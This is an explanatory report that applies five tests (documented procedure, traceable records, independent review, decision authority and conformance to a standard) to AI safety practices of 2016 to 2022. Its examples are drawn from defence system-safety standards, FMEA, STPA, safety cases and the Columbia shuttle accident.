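# Telling a borrowed safety-engineering method from a borrowed metaphor: five tests applied to AI safety practice before 2023

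## What safety engineers do and what AI safety borrowed from them

Safety engineering is the branch of engineering that tries to keep technical systems from harming people, property and the environment. Its methods come from industries in which a failure can kill, such as aviation, nuclear power, railways and weapons. Engineers try to work out in advance how a system could do harm, judge how bad and likely each harm is, change the design, and record what they did. The results can be very good. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 as 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

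AI safety is a younger field than safety engineering, and its members disagree about its boundaries. Some use the name to mean preventing accidents, and others to mean alignment, the effort to steer AI systems toward human values and goals. From about 2016, researchers and companies in the field adopted much of the safety engineer's vocabulary, including hazards, failure modes, audits, red teams and assurance. Terms are easier to adopt than the work behind them, so the question here is how an outsider can tell whether the field adopted both. A method transfer occurs when people in AI safety carry out the old procedure, with the records, reviews and decisions that make it work. If a term or picture guides their thinking but prescribes no steps, records or decisions, it is a borrowed metaphor.

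### One hazard, from discovery to acceptance

A software error in a self-driving car shows what the procedure involves. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives it as a sample hazard. A calculation goes wrong and returns "Not a Number", the marker computers use for a result without a numerical value, where the planning software expects a speed limit. The car may then accelerate out of control. This could happen, for example, because every comparison of size with Not a Number is false in standard computer arithmetic, so a check on whether the car is exceeding its limit never triggers.

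The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers usually cite as MIL-STD-882E, describes how to handle such a hazard. AI researchers had this version before 2023, when the Air Force's revision, *Standard Practice System Safety*, came out.

Safety engineers start by identifying hazards. A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm, and the Department of Defense distinguishes it from a mishap, which is the harmful event itself. In the car example, the invalid speed limit is the hazard and the crash is the mishap. Analysts look for hazards in the hardware, the software, the points where people and machines interact, and the setting in which the system will work. They record each one in a hazard log, which is maintained for the life of the system. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses a narrower definition from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer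 of the field, in which a hazard is a system state that will lead to an accident when combined with worst-case conditions in the surroundings. This definition keeps attention on what designers can control, such as whether the car ever plans with a speed limit that is not a number, rather than on outside conditions such as an icy road.

Next the engineers rate the risk, which combines the severity of the possible harm with its probability. The Department of Defense has four categories of severity. The highest, "catastrophic", covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage and losses of $10 million or more. Probability runs from "frequent" down to "improbable", with a further level for hazards that no longer exist. A matrix assigns a risk level to each pair. A catastrophic mishap is a high risk if its probability is "occasional", a serious risk if "remote"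 and a medium risk if "improbable". It is never rated low, and it stops being rated only when the hazard is removed. Training and warnings don't count as removal.

Engineers assess software differently because past data cannot show how often a single software function will fail. They combine severity with the degree of control that the software has over the machine. If the car's planner commands the acceleration and nothing else can step in, it falls into the most demanding class. The team must then analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If the team leaves any of this incomplete, the software's contribution is recorded as a high risk, and the program manager must document a choice between paying for the missing work and seeking formal acceptance of that risk.

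Then come the controls, in a fixed order of preference. Khlaaf leaves the controls out of the sample entry, but the order is easy to apply to it:

1. Remove the hazard by design, for instance by storing speed limits in a format that has no way to express Not a Number.
2. Alter the design to make the mishap rarer or milder, say by capping the acceleration that the planner can request.
3. Add a device that interrupts the sequence, such as a separate monitor that rejects invalid values and brings the car to a controlled stop.
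4. Add a warning for the driver.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment, though for the two gravest categories of harm engineers should avoid using these alone.

The engineers then have to verify that the control is in place and that it works, by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection. For the monitor, a tester might feed invalid values into the planner and check whether the car stops. The team records the result in the log and rates the risk again.

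Some risk usually remains, which engineers call residual risk. An earlier edition of the same standard, the Department of Defense's *MIL STD 882D System Safety* (2000), required programs to report this risk to the appropriate authority and have that authority accept it. The 2012 edition requires acceptance before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to the known hazard. For serious and high risks, a representative of the future users must also formally concur. If accident reports later show that the risk is higher than people thought, someone must accept it again.

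To limit residual risk, the National Academies use the idea of tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given context. They note that the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than is accepted in air travel today. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as the risk that the proper authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. This second definition is less satisfying ethically but easier to check, because an acceptance leaves a record.

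In a safety case, engineers claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting, and they back the claim with evidence and an organised argument. For the car, the claim might be that the planner never acts on an invalid speed limit on the roads it was designed for. The evidence would be the code analysis and the test results, and the argument would be the reasons they are sufficient to support the claim. A standard is a published set of requirements, and conformance means demonstrating that one has met them. The National Academies point to IEC 61508, which contains basic safety requirements for electronic and programmable systems, and to the standards that adapt those requirements for road vehicles, railways and aviation.

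### When a metaphor is enough

The philosopher Mary Hesse divided analogies into three parts. Her standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* retells, compares gas molecules to billiard balls. The positive analogy contains the properties they share, such as mass. The negative analogy contains the differences, such as colour, which molecules lack. The neutral analogy contains whatever is still unsettled, such as whether balls and molecules present the same cross-section when they collide. John Maynard Keynes had used similar terms in 1921, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013).

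The comparison between AI and older technologies can be divided in the same way. Language models are like aircraft in that people build and release them, and both can harm people who had no say in the matter. But failure rates do not carry over. A hardware component fails at random and engineers can measure how often, whereas software, as Khlaaf stresses, fails systematically because of its design. A trained model is even less like hardware, since its design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The neutral part includes the question of whether anyone can estimate the probability of a given harm from a general-purpose model, which Khlaaf calls an open problem.

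Hesse's neutral part makes analogies useful because it suggests things to investigate. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a compound being tested as a remedy for spasms made mice curve their tails into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed by analogy that the compound might also relieve pain, and trials on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people confirmed it. Analogies can also mislead. Some nineteenth-century physicists pictured atoms as tuning forks and searched the spectra for harmonic patterns, until quantum mechanics explained the lines in an entirely different way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worse possibility, in which researchers get stuck in an unproductive analogy and keep producing data that fit it.

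Calling a practice a metaphor is not a criticism, because a team that thinks about "hazards" may notice problems it would otherwise have missed, even if it keeps no hazard log. The word becomes a problem when readers take it as a guarantee. Khlaaf warns that terms implying compliance with established safety properties can give stakeholders a false sense of safety when the rigour behind them is missing.

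Calling a practice a method does not endorse it, because a procedure can be borrowed in full and still be the wrong one. Khlaaf objects that AI researchers took FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis, a stepwise review of how each part can fail), which was made for hardware that fails at random, and applied it to systems that fail in other ways.

### The loans of 2016 to 2022

AI researchers and companies borrowed from hardware safety, computer security and system safety, and Khlaaf surveys much of this borrowing. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treated safety as the prevention of accidents, and Papernot and colleagues applied security engineers' threat modelling to machine learning, studying who might attack a system and how. Raji and colleagues drew on FMEA in 2020 for a framework of internal audits. In 2021 Twitter ran a bounty challenge for algorithmic bias, modelled on the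 bug bounties that companies pay people for reporting security flaws. In 2022 Perez and colleagues and Ganguli and colleagues published studies of red teaming for language models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice back through cybersecurity to military war games. Also in 2022, Khlaaf and four co-authors adapted the Defense Department's standard to language models that write code, and Dobbe recommended STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), which looks for unsafe control actions across a whole system, including its people and institutions.

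### Five tests

For each of these loans, five tests can help to show whether a working method came with the word.

1. *Documented procedure*: a written sequence of steps exists that people outside the original team could follow. This test detects practices that share a name but consist of whatever each team happened to do.
2. *Traceable records*: for each finding, a record links the problem to its control, to the evidence that the control works, and to the person who accepted what remained. It detects findings that went missing between discovery and release.
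3. *Independent review*: someone outside the team, with no stake in the outcome, examines the work. It detects blind spots and self-interest.
4. *Decision authority tied to findings*: a named person or body must act on the findings before release and has the power to delay or stop it. It detects analysis without consequences.
5. *Conformance to a standard*: the developer has shown that the work meets published requirements that it did not write for itself. It detects terms that mean whatever their user wants them to mean.

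This report assembles the five tests from engineering standards and published criticism. They are not an established instrument, and nobody has validated them. The first, second and fourth closely follow the Department of Defense's documented approach, hazard tracking system and rule that risks be accepted before exposure. The first also responds to Khlaaf's complaint that AI papers proposed risk methods in too little detail for anyone to implement them fully. Dobbe's caution that a lack of independence can compromise an audit supports the third. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists planned audits, inspections and traceable, standardised documentation among the common tools of safety-critical industries. On the fifth, the National Academies say that evidence of compliance is always necessary and that certification is obligatory in some sectors.

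A later dispute over the safety case illustrates why the fifth test is included. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI labs have redefined the safety case as a way to set targets, when in engineering it is meant to substantiate a claim that a system meets them.

Khlaaf is the main critic behind the tests and also the lead author of one of the practices they will judge, the adaptation of the military standard, which is a reason to check the criticism against the standards themselves. A more basic objection is that AI safety may not be a kind of engineering. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that treating the field as a branch of safety engineering excludes projects that a broader conception would include. The tests do not need to settle this, because they apply only to practices that use engineering's terms.

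The practices examined here date from before the end of 2022, and later work serves only as commentary or comparison. Khlaaf's March 2023 survey and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) are both commentary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that numerous AI companies now have internal red-teaming practices and that some developers include basic risk matrices in their safety frameworks, but neither development improves the record of a practice from 2020. The evidence is also limited to public sources. If a company kept a thorough hazard log that no outsider saw, as some may have, the tests can establish only that no public trace of one exists.

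## Documented procedures and traceable records

To pass the first test, a written procedure must specify everything a second team would need: what the analysts start with, which steps they take, what skills they need, when they may stop and what they hand over at the end. An instruction to "consider possible harms before release" specifies none of this, so two teams could both follow it without producing anything they could compare.

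FMEA and STPA, which AI researchers had both taken up by 2022, show how much detail is needed.

### FMEA on a bicycle brake

FMEA starts from a description of a product or of the process that makes it. People who know the system work through it part by part with someone who knows the method. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) divides the work into seven steps. The example below applies them to a factory worker who bolts the front brake to a bicycle. The scores come from *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, a guide for manufacturers.

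1. List the functions of the product or the steps of the process. Here, the bolt must hold the brake to the fork.
2. Identify the failure modes, meaning the ways each function or step can go wrong. The worker may leave the bolt too loose.
3. Identify the effect and score its severity from 1 to 10. The brake comes off when the rider pulls the lever. Failures that affect safety score 9 or 10, and the team chooses 10.
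4. Identify the cause and score how often it occurs. The worker's wrench has drifted out of adjustment, which in similar factories spoils about one bolt in 15,000. That scores 3.
5. Identify the existing controls and score detection. An inspector squeezes the lever once, which has a low chance of exposing a loose bolt. That scores 6.
6. Multiply the scores to get the risk priority number: 10 × 3 × 6 = 180.
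7. Recommend actions, starting with the highest numbers. A wrench that measures every bolt and rejects loose ones might bring the detection score down to 2 and the product down to 60.

The usual convention gives higher scores to failures that are harder to detect, and a 10 means that no known control would catch the failure. Rismani and colleagues describe a scale that runs the other way, from least to most likely to be detected. If a team multiplied by scores from that scale, better inspection would make the bicycle look more dangerous. This may only be a slip in the description, but a reader who followed it exactly would rank failures in the wrong order, so a procedure has to define its scales as well as its steps.

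The car industry's version is more explicit about how an analysis begins and ends. In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American industry body, and its German counterpart, the VDA, merged their manuals into one handbook. AIAG (2019) lists the handbook's seven steps as planning and preparation, structure analysis, function analysis, failure analysis, risk analysis, optimisation and results documentation. VDA QMC's white paper *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) describes each step. The team sets the boundaries of the analysis at the start. During optimisation it gives each action an owner and a deadline, and confirms that the action worked. At the end it writes a report of the scope and results.

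### The trouble with multiplying

Suppose the same factory also scratches the paint on one bicycle in eight. A scratch is a slight annoyance, so the team scores its severity at 3. The team scores frequency at 8, and detection also at 8 because inspectors have only a remote chance of noticing a fine scratch. The product of the three scores is 192, so the scratch ranks above the loose brake.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain that the problem comes from multiplying scores that are only rankings. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of three such scores has no clear meaning. The 1,000 possible combinations yield only 120 different products, and 24 quite different combinations all give 60. A one-point disagreement about severity also has uneven effects. It would add 64 to the product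 for the scratch, while the step from 9 to 10 added only 18 for the brake.

The 2019 handbook replaced the risk priority number with tables that assign a priority for action, and teams consider severity, occurrence and detection individually as well as in combination. People could find the flaw and replace the faulty step because the whole calculation was written down.

Writing a procedure down does not guarantee that two teams will reach the same result. In 2009 two groups of staff from the same English hospital trust each carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?* (Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber, 2012) reports that the groups drew similar maps of the process but identified different failures and gave them very different risk priority numbers. Shebl and colleagues then compared the results with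 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. The groups had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither group had listed. Two groups and 22 incidents are limited evidence, and staff rarely report everything that goes wrong. Still, the study gives no reason to think that repeatable steps produce repeatable findings, and the test requires only the steps.

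A written procedure also does not show that anyone used it. Dean Franklin and colleagues estimate from published studies that one hospital FMEA takes about 96 hours of staff time, spread over eight meetings. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in children's hospital care in which staff proposed 19 analyses and completed eight. The participants did not have time for seven of the others.

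### STPA on a self-driving car

Unlike FMEA, which starts from the parts that could break, STPA starts from what people could lose. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) sets out the method in four steps. The self-driving car that receives "Not a Number" as its speed limit can illustrate them.

1. *Define the purpose of the analysis.* The people with a stake in the car name the losses they will not accept, such as death or injury. The analysts then look for states of the whole system that would lead to such a loss in the worst conditions, for example "the car is moving too fast to stop for what is ahead". They turn each of these hazards round to make a constraint: the car must always be able to stop for what is ahead.
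2. *Model the control structure.* The analysts draw a map of who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back. The planning software commands the motor and receives readings from the speed sensor. Above the planner there may be a driver who can brake, a company that sends out updates and a regulator.
3. *Identify unsafe control actions.* For each command, the analysts ask whether harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives the wrong one or gives it at the wrong time. One answer is that the planner commands acceleration when the car is already at the limit.
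4. *Identify loss scenarios.* The analysts explain how each unsafe action could come about. The planner may have received an invalid limit, so that its check for speeding never triggers. They also look for safe commands that go astray, as when the planner orders braking and the motor does not respond.

In the scenario with the invalid limit, the comparison follows the rules of computer arithmetic, and the motor does what the planner commands. An analyst who asks only how each part can break may miss this scenario, although a careful FMEA team could list "sends an invalid value" as a failure mode. Leveson's approach treats safety as a problem of control, so analysts look for missing or badly enforced constraints as well as broken parts. They do not estimate probabilities, but they can still set priorities because they trace every finding to a loss and can rank the losses.

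An outsider can easily check whether an analysis follows some of the rules in the *STPA Handbook*. Each hazard statement has to name the system, the condition to prevent and the losses it could lead to. It should not mention individual components, such as the brakes, or use the word "unsafe", which leaves the danger undefined. A list of more than about seven to ten hazards probably contains too much detail.

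It is less clear when the analysis is finished. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal approach to the last step, partly to help new practitioners who get stuck and to give reviewers a way to find gaps in the scenarios. This suggests teams using the 2018 version relied a good deal on experience to judge whether they had finished.

### When the right steps give the wrong analysis

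Khlaaf objects to FMEA because hardware fails at random, while software fails because of its design. Radiation may disturb a circuit at any moment, and engineers can work out the average time between failures by observing enough copies of a part. A race condition, in which two threads of a program use the same memory at the wrong moment, may look as random to the user, but it can recur until someone changes the design. Engineers cannot tell from a count of failures which design decision caused them.

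FMEA is also limited in scope because it targets defects in components and does not account for harms that emerge when components without defects interact. In established industries, engineers use it as part of a wider assessment of the whole system. Khlaaf suspects that the name "software FMEA" misled some researchers, because the term usually refers to work on programmable controllers and chips, at a much lower level than most software.

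The scoring guide in the bicycle example reserves its lowest occurrence score for when "almost identical processes" have never failed. A factory that has built bicycles for years can check its records for failures. A newly trained model has no almost identical predecessor with a long record, so its developers would have to guess the score, and multiplying it by the other scores would produce a number that looks precise but rests on a guess.

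The objection is weaker against the early steps. Listing what a system does, how each function could go wrong and who would suffer doesn't require failure rates. Hospitals are a useful comparison because prescribing a drug is not a hardware process either. Dean Franklin and colleagues suggest that FMEA may have had problems in hospitals because it came from engineering, where failure rates are easier to quantify. They advise hospitals to keep mapping the process jointly but not to rely on the scores. An AI developer could do the same.

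A qualified team could complete every step of an FMEA on a language model in the right order, and so pass the test for a documented procedure, but end up with a ranking that means very little.

A poor fit is a reason to adapt a procedure, and there are good precedents for doing so. In 2001 the US Veterans Administration introduced a version of FMEA for healthcare. It uses four-point scales instead of ten-point scales, and teams score detectability only if a decision tree shows that a failure needs further action. Anyone can see and debate these changes. If a developer changes a procedure without saying how, outsiders cannot tell whether any of the original remains.

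For AI, Khlaaf proposes starting from the military's system safety standard and adding an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system is designed to work. The idea comes from automated driving, where a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. A general-purpose model would need a separate assessment for each intended use. Aviation authorities similarly certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying "vehicles" in general.

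The proposal leaves open the problem of estimating probabilities, which makes a tolerable level of risk hard to set. Khlaaf adds that many techniques that give engineers confidence in ordinary software, such as mathematical verification of the code, had no ready equivalent for models. Engineers built the original method's track record on aircraft and reactors, so the developers of an adapted version have to establish confidence in the changed parts again. Even with little history, a method that fits seems a better choice than an established one that measures the wrong thing.

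### What a hazard log contains

The second test is whether traceable records show that people did the work and acted on it. The Department of Defense requires at least eight data elements in the hazard log, which it calls a hazard tracking system. The table applies them to the self-driving car, using invented entries.

| Data element | Possible entry | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Identified hazard | The planner receives Not a Number as a speed limit | Whether the team described a condition it can control |
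| Associated mishaps | The car accelerates out of control and hits someone | Whether the severity rating matches the harm |
| Risk assessments | Initial: high. Target: medium. For the road trial: serious | Whether a rating fell without a control to explain it |
| Identified mitigation measures | A new number format; a cap on acceleration; a separate monitor | Whether the team looked for a way to remove the hazard |
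| Selected mitigation measures | The monitor | Which stronger options the team turned down |
| Hazard status | Open until after the road trial | Whether someone closed the hazard too early |
| Verification of risk reductions | Report of a test in which the monitor stopped the car after each invalid value | Whether the control works |
| Risk acceptances | Name, date and the trial that the acceptance covers | Whether someone accepted the risk before the trial began |

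The initial risk rating is a fixed baseline from before any controls are applied. The target rating is the level the program manager plans to reach. An event rating covers a particular occasion, such as a trial or the first use in the field, with the hardware and software as they are on that day. One system may therefore need several ratings and several signatures during its life.

*MIL-STD-882E* (Thacker, 2012) recommends describing each hazard by its source, mechanism and outcome. For example, a sharp edge is a source, contact with bare skin is the mechanism and a cut is the outcome. Applied to AI, this would rule out single-word entries such as "bias" or "misuse". An optional task in the standard adds fields including the cause, the person responsible for the next action, a running log and the hardware or software version the entry applies to.

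The links between the fields matter more than the number of fields. Suppose a reviewer starts from the signature for the road trial and works backwards. The signature leads to a rating of "serious", which depends on the monitor, which depends on the test report. The report shows that the tester used release 4 of the software, but the car in the trial ran release 5, which had a rewritten monitor. Each document is in order when read alone, so the reviewer finds the problem only by following the links. Working backwards could also show that the manager signed a week before the test, or that three hazards rely on the same monitor, so that one fault would bring back all three.

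A reviewer who works forwards from each hazard may find one for which nobody selected a control, or a control that nobody tested. If the log includes the options that the team rejected, the reviewer can ask why the team chose a monitor over a number format that would have removed the hazard. A report that presents only the final design would not prompt that question.

The Department of Defense requires that both the contractor and the government have access to the log, and the government keeps rights to the data. The people who built the system therefore do not control the only copy. Without a record, nobody can check whether the person who signed for a risk had the authority to do so.

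STPA also produces a traceable record, because analysts link each constraint to a hazard and each hazard to a loss. A reviewer can use these links to find a loss that no constraint guards against. The record doesn't replace a log, because it contains no signatures or test results.

### How a safety case joins the records together

A log deals with hazards one at a time, so someone still has to argue that the controls and tests together make the system safe enough. Many industries make this argument in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the safety case's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

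In the car's safety case, the claim is that the planner never acts on an invalid speed limit. Suppose the evidence is a report that a tester fed the planner 10,000 invalid values and the monitor caught every one. The argument linking this evidence to the claim would be that the 10,000 values cover every kind of invalid value the map service can send, that the monitor still works when the planner is overloaded, and that the tested software is the software in the cars. Each of these statements also needs evidence, and a reviewer can challenge any of them.

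Engineers often draw the structure of a safety case as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation, a common format, the main claim is a goal at the top. Strategies below it divide it into smaller goals, and references to data and results are at the bottom. By 2014 about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

AI researchers began writing safety cases in significant numbers in 2024, too late to count among the practices of 2016 to 2022, but their early attempts show what can be lost when a method is borrowed. In one, Feakins and colleagues found a claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence directly beneath it but no argument connecting the two. Evidence for such a claim might be hacking tasks that the model failed. Readers would then have to work out for themselves why failing those tasks rules out every new kind of attack,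 and whether the testers tried hard enough to make the model succeed.

They also object that many AI safety cases begin only at deployment or say little about earlier stages. In safety engineering, a team starts the case when it starts the design and keeps it up to date until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. On this view, a safety case for a model would also cover decisions about training, such as whether to remove material on chemical weapons from the data. If the developer writes the case after training, the easiest argument left is that nobody found a problem.

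The criticism needs some qualification. The missing argument is a single example, so it doesn't show how common the fault is. Some of the AI researchers had also narrowed their scope openly. Clymer and colleagues, who wrote an influential early framework, said they were focusing on deployment decisions and that others could adapt the framework to training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some later work discusses development. They write from within the assurance field and naturally judge AI safety cases by its customs.

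Feakins and colleagues' main point holds despite these qualifications. AI researchers justified safety cases by saying that safety-critical industries use them, but that reason holds only if AI safety cases also use those industries' techniques. If they use none of them, Feakins and colleagues argue, people should describe the practice as presenting evidence of safety at deployment. The safety case would then be a borrowed metaphor, in this report's terms.

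They also warn of paper safety, in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer has already decided. Traceable records make this harder because someone has to produce and date the test, but people can also fill in a log mechanically.

As a remedy, they suggest basing the case on a risk assessment that runs through the whole life of the system, with a hazard log as one of its tools. In their view, AI developers are in some ways well placed to keep such logs, because developers already publish evaluations and system cards that describe a model's risks and the measures against them. These publications could supply many of the entries, but a log would also have to link each risk to a particular measure, a test of that measure on the released version, and the person who accepted the remaining risk.

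### What passes and what fails

A practice can do well on one test and badly on the other. Researchers may publish a detailed procedure that nobody has used, which passes the procedure test but fails the records test. A company may instead keep careful notes of improvised work. The table gives the criteria for both tests.

| Result | Documented procedure | Traceable records |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | The document fixes the inputs, steps, skills, stopping point and output, and states any changes to the original method. Another team could repeat the work. | A reviewer can follow each significant finding to a control, to a test of that control and to a named person who accepted the remaining risk. |
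| Partly passes | The main steps are on paper, but another team would have to guess at something important, such as how to score a harm or when to stop. | Records of findings and controls exist, but some links are missing. For example, a report lists harms and safeguards without showing which safeguard addresses which harm, or whether anyone tested it. |
| Fails | The document names a method or a goal and leaves the steps to each team. | Only a summary or a general assurance exists, and a reviewer cannot follow any single finding to its outcome. |

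## Independent review and the authority to stop

An outsider can trace every hazard in a log through to the signature without learning whether anyone outside the team checked the ratings or whether the person who signed could have refused. A practice has to pass separate tests for independent review and decision authority, because a reviewer may be free to speak but unable to stop anything, and a manager who can cancel a release may hear only from people who want it to go ahead.

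### Degrees of independence

IEC 61508, the basic safety standard for electronic and programmable systems, requires an assessment by someone independent of the work. Depending on the stakes, the assessor may be another person, department or organisation. The standard grades the stakes with a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, based on how heavily people rely on the safety system. For a shutdown system that rarely has to act, level 1 means that it fails fewer than one in ten times when needed, and level 4 means fewer than one in 10,000.

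The scale below follows Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, in which the automation company, which sells such assessments, quotes the standard's 2010 edition.

| Safety integrity level | Minimum assessor | Preferable in some cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent person | |
| 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| 4 | Independent organisation | |

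If the engineers needed the self-driving car's monitor to reach level 3, the company would have to use a separate department to assess it, and might do better to hire another organisation. An assessment by only a colleague who had not worked on the monitor would not be enough.

Assessors need access to more than the finished product. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) distinguishes assessment from auditing, which checks whether people follow the safety procedures, and from validation, which checks whether the product meets its requirements. An assessor uses the results of both but also judges whether the requirements were right. For example, validation might confirm that the monitor rejects every value on the team's list of invalid speed limits, while an assessor would also ask whether the list is complete.

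A checklist can't answer that question, so the assessment depends on the assessor's technical competence. The assessment also has to come early enough to matter. IEC 61511, a related standard for safety systems in industrial plants, defines five stages for assessments and requires at least one assessment before the plant starts up.

The grades measure distance on an organisation chart, which is easy to check but leaves out money. An outside firm may depend on the developer for its next contract, and a colleague in another department may depend on the same director for promotion. The US Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) goes further by requiring a senior official outside the program to approve each member of a review team, to keep out organisational, professional and personal influence from the program's managers. The team reports directly to that official, and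 the program manager has to correct the problems it finds to the official's satisfaction.

### Who may sign for a risk

At the end of an assessment under IEC 61508, the assessors recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. Someone else makes the decision. US defence practice is unusually clear about who that is, because the risk level determines the rank of the person who must sign:

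- The program manager may accept low and medium risks.
- A program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, must accept serious risks. The Air Force has since renamed this post "portfolio acquisition executive", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force delivers on acquisition transformation, redesignates executives as PAEs*.
- The component acquisition executive, the top acquisition official of a service such as the Army, must accept high risks.

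For serious and high risks, a representative of the users must concur before the risk is accepted. This representative holds a rank equal to that of the person accepting the risk. Forbes (2015) explains in *ESOH Risk Management for Fielded Systems* that users must concur because the operators and maintainers, not the officials who buy the system, will be exposed to the danger.

All of this has to happen before anyone exposes people to a known hazard. According to slides from NDIA, a defence industry association, this requirement dates from March 2007. Under the older concept of residual risk, acceptance was required only after the engineers had applied all their controls, so it didn't cover earlier events such as road trials.

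Suppose the Army buys the self-driving car to carry supplies between bases. After the road trial the engineers improve the monitor and test it again. They judge that a fatal crash is now "improbable", which makes it a medium risk. The program manager accepts it and the Army puts 200 vehicles into service. A year later the rating rises:

1. A driver reports that a vehicle surged forward while it was loading a new map. The driver braked in time. Engineers find that the monitor responds too slowly when the computer is busy.
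2. They record the report in the hazard log and rate the risk again. The severity is still catastrophic. The probability moves up one level to "remote", meaning unlikely but possible during the life of a vehicle, and the risk becomes serious.
3. The program manager's signature covered a medium risk, so it is no longer sufficient. The program manager has no authority to sign for the new one.
4. The users' representative examines the evidence. The representative might agree to concur only if the vehicles stay below 30 kilometres per hour until the engineers have repaired the monitor.
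5. The program executive officer accepts the risk on those terms or refuses. The log records the decision, and the government keeps the details of the vehicle's configuration that supported it.

Taken literally, the rule requires the vehicles to stay parked from the second step to the fifth. Forbes calls this an impossible situation for equipment already in use, because officials must either accept the risk instantly or suspend the whole system. In September 2015 the Air Force adopted a compromise for high risks. The program manager has 24 hours to notify the acquisition executive and the users' representative. Unless one of them objects, the notice creates a temporary acceptance of the risk, typically lasting several days. The program manager must submit a fuller request before that acceptance expires.

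The compromise is practical, but it weakens the rule. Silence counts as consent, so crews may fly for days with a high risk that no senior official has signed for. The deadline and the named recipients at least let a reviewer check afterwards who knew about the risk and when.

Forbes's account also shows that the power to accept a risk differs from the power to stop. The program manager and the acquisition executive can only recommend grounding a fleet of aircraft. Each operational commander decides for the aircraft under their command, and may keep flying them even when the executive has refused to accept the risk. Anyone applying the test for decision authority therefore has to find the person who can halt the system and check that the findings reach that person.

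The defence rule also has a weakness that involves both tests. Because a hazard's rating determines who signs, a program manager who keeps the rating at "improbable" also keeps the decision. The Department of Defense generally takes "improbable" to mean less than one chance in a million, but a new system seldom has a long enough track record to prove that. Without good data, the rating depends on judgement, and the people making it may prefer not to refer the decision to their superiors. An independent reviewer who checks the ratings makes it harder to keep one low for that reason.

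### Findings without authority at NASA

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and broken a hole in the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concludes that NASA's organisation contributed as much to the accident as the foam did.

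While the shuttle was still in orbit, a group of engineers called the Debris Assessment Team studied the strike. The board found that the team had good leaders and the right expertise. But its charter was vague and it had little direct connection to the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight. The board considered this the most compelling reason for the poor communication about the strike.

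NASA's Critical Items List tracked 5,396 shuttle hazards, but a review committee had found in 1988 that NASA used few formal criteria when deciding on exceptions for listed items, and that the written justifications seemed biased toward proving the design safe.

NASA also had safety offices, but they depended on the people they were supposed to check. Programs "bought" safety services from NASA's centres, so they were paying for the experts who oversaw them. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the shuttle program and headquarters. He advised the program on safety and also ran the pre-launch safety review for headquarters, so he was reviewing his own work.

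Some of these people had considerable formal power. NASA officials told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, and the safety office at headquarters signed the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly. The board concluded that the officials' description was inaccurate. The safety organisation could not carry out its own detailed analyses. Its staff had to approve the program's work or argue against it in meetings where the other side almost always had more information, so the safety office's signature offered little protection.

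Reviewers had warned NASA about this for 17 years, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recounts:

- In 1986 the Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger, called for an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give its head that authority.
- In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that safety offices at the centres got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. NASA did not centralise the funding.
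- In 1999 a team that NASA itself had chartered found the safety organisation insufficiently independent.
- In 2002 a task force found no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed that such a function hold one of three "keys" to a launch, with NASA and its main contractor holding the others.

The reviewers were free to speak and largely agreed, but none of them could make NASA act, so the arrangements they criticised were still in place when Columbia flew.

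The board did not consider the three keys a perfect solution, but it wanted an independent body able to shut down flight preparations or intervene after launch. The journalist Graham Warwick quotes a board member, Stephen Turcotte, as saying that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board recommended a Technical Engineering Authority, funded directly by headquarters. According to Spaceflight Now, only this authority would be allowed to grant exceptions to technical standards. It would also run the hazard reporting systems, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch.

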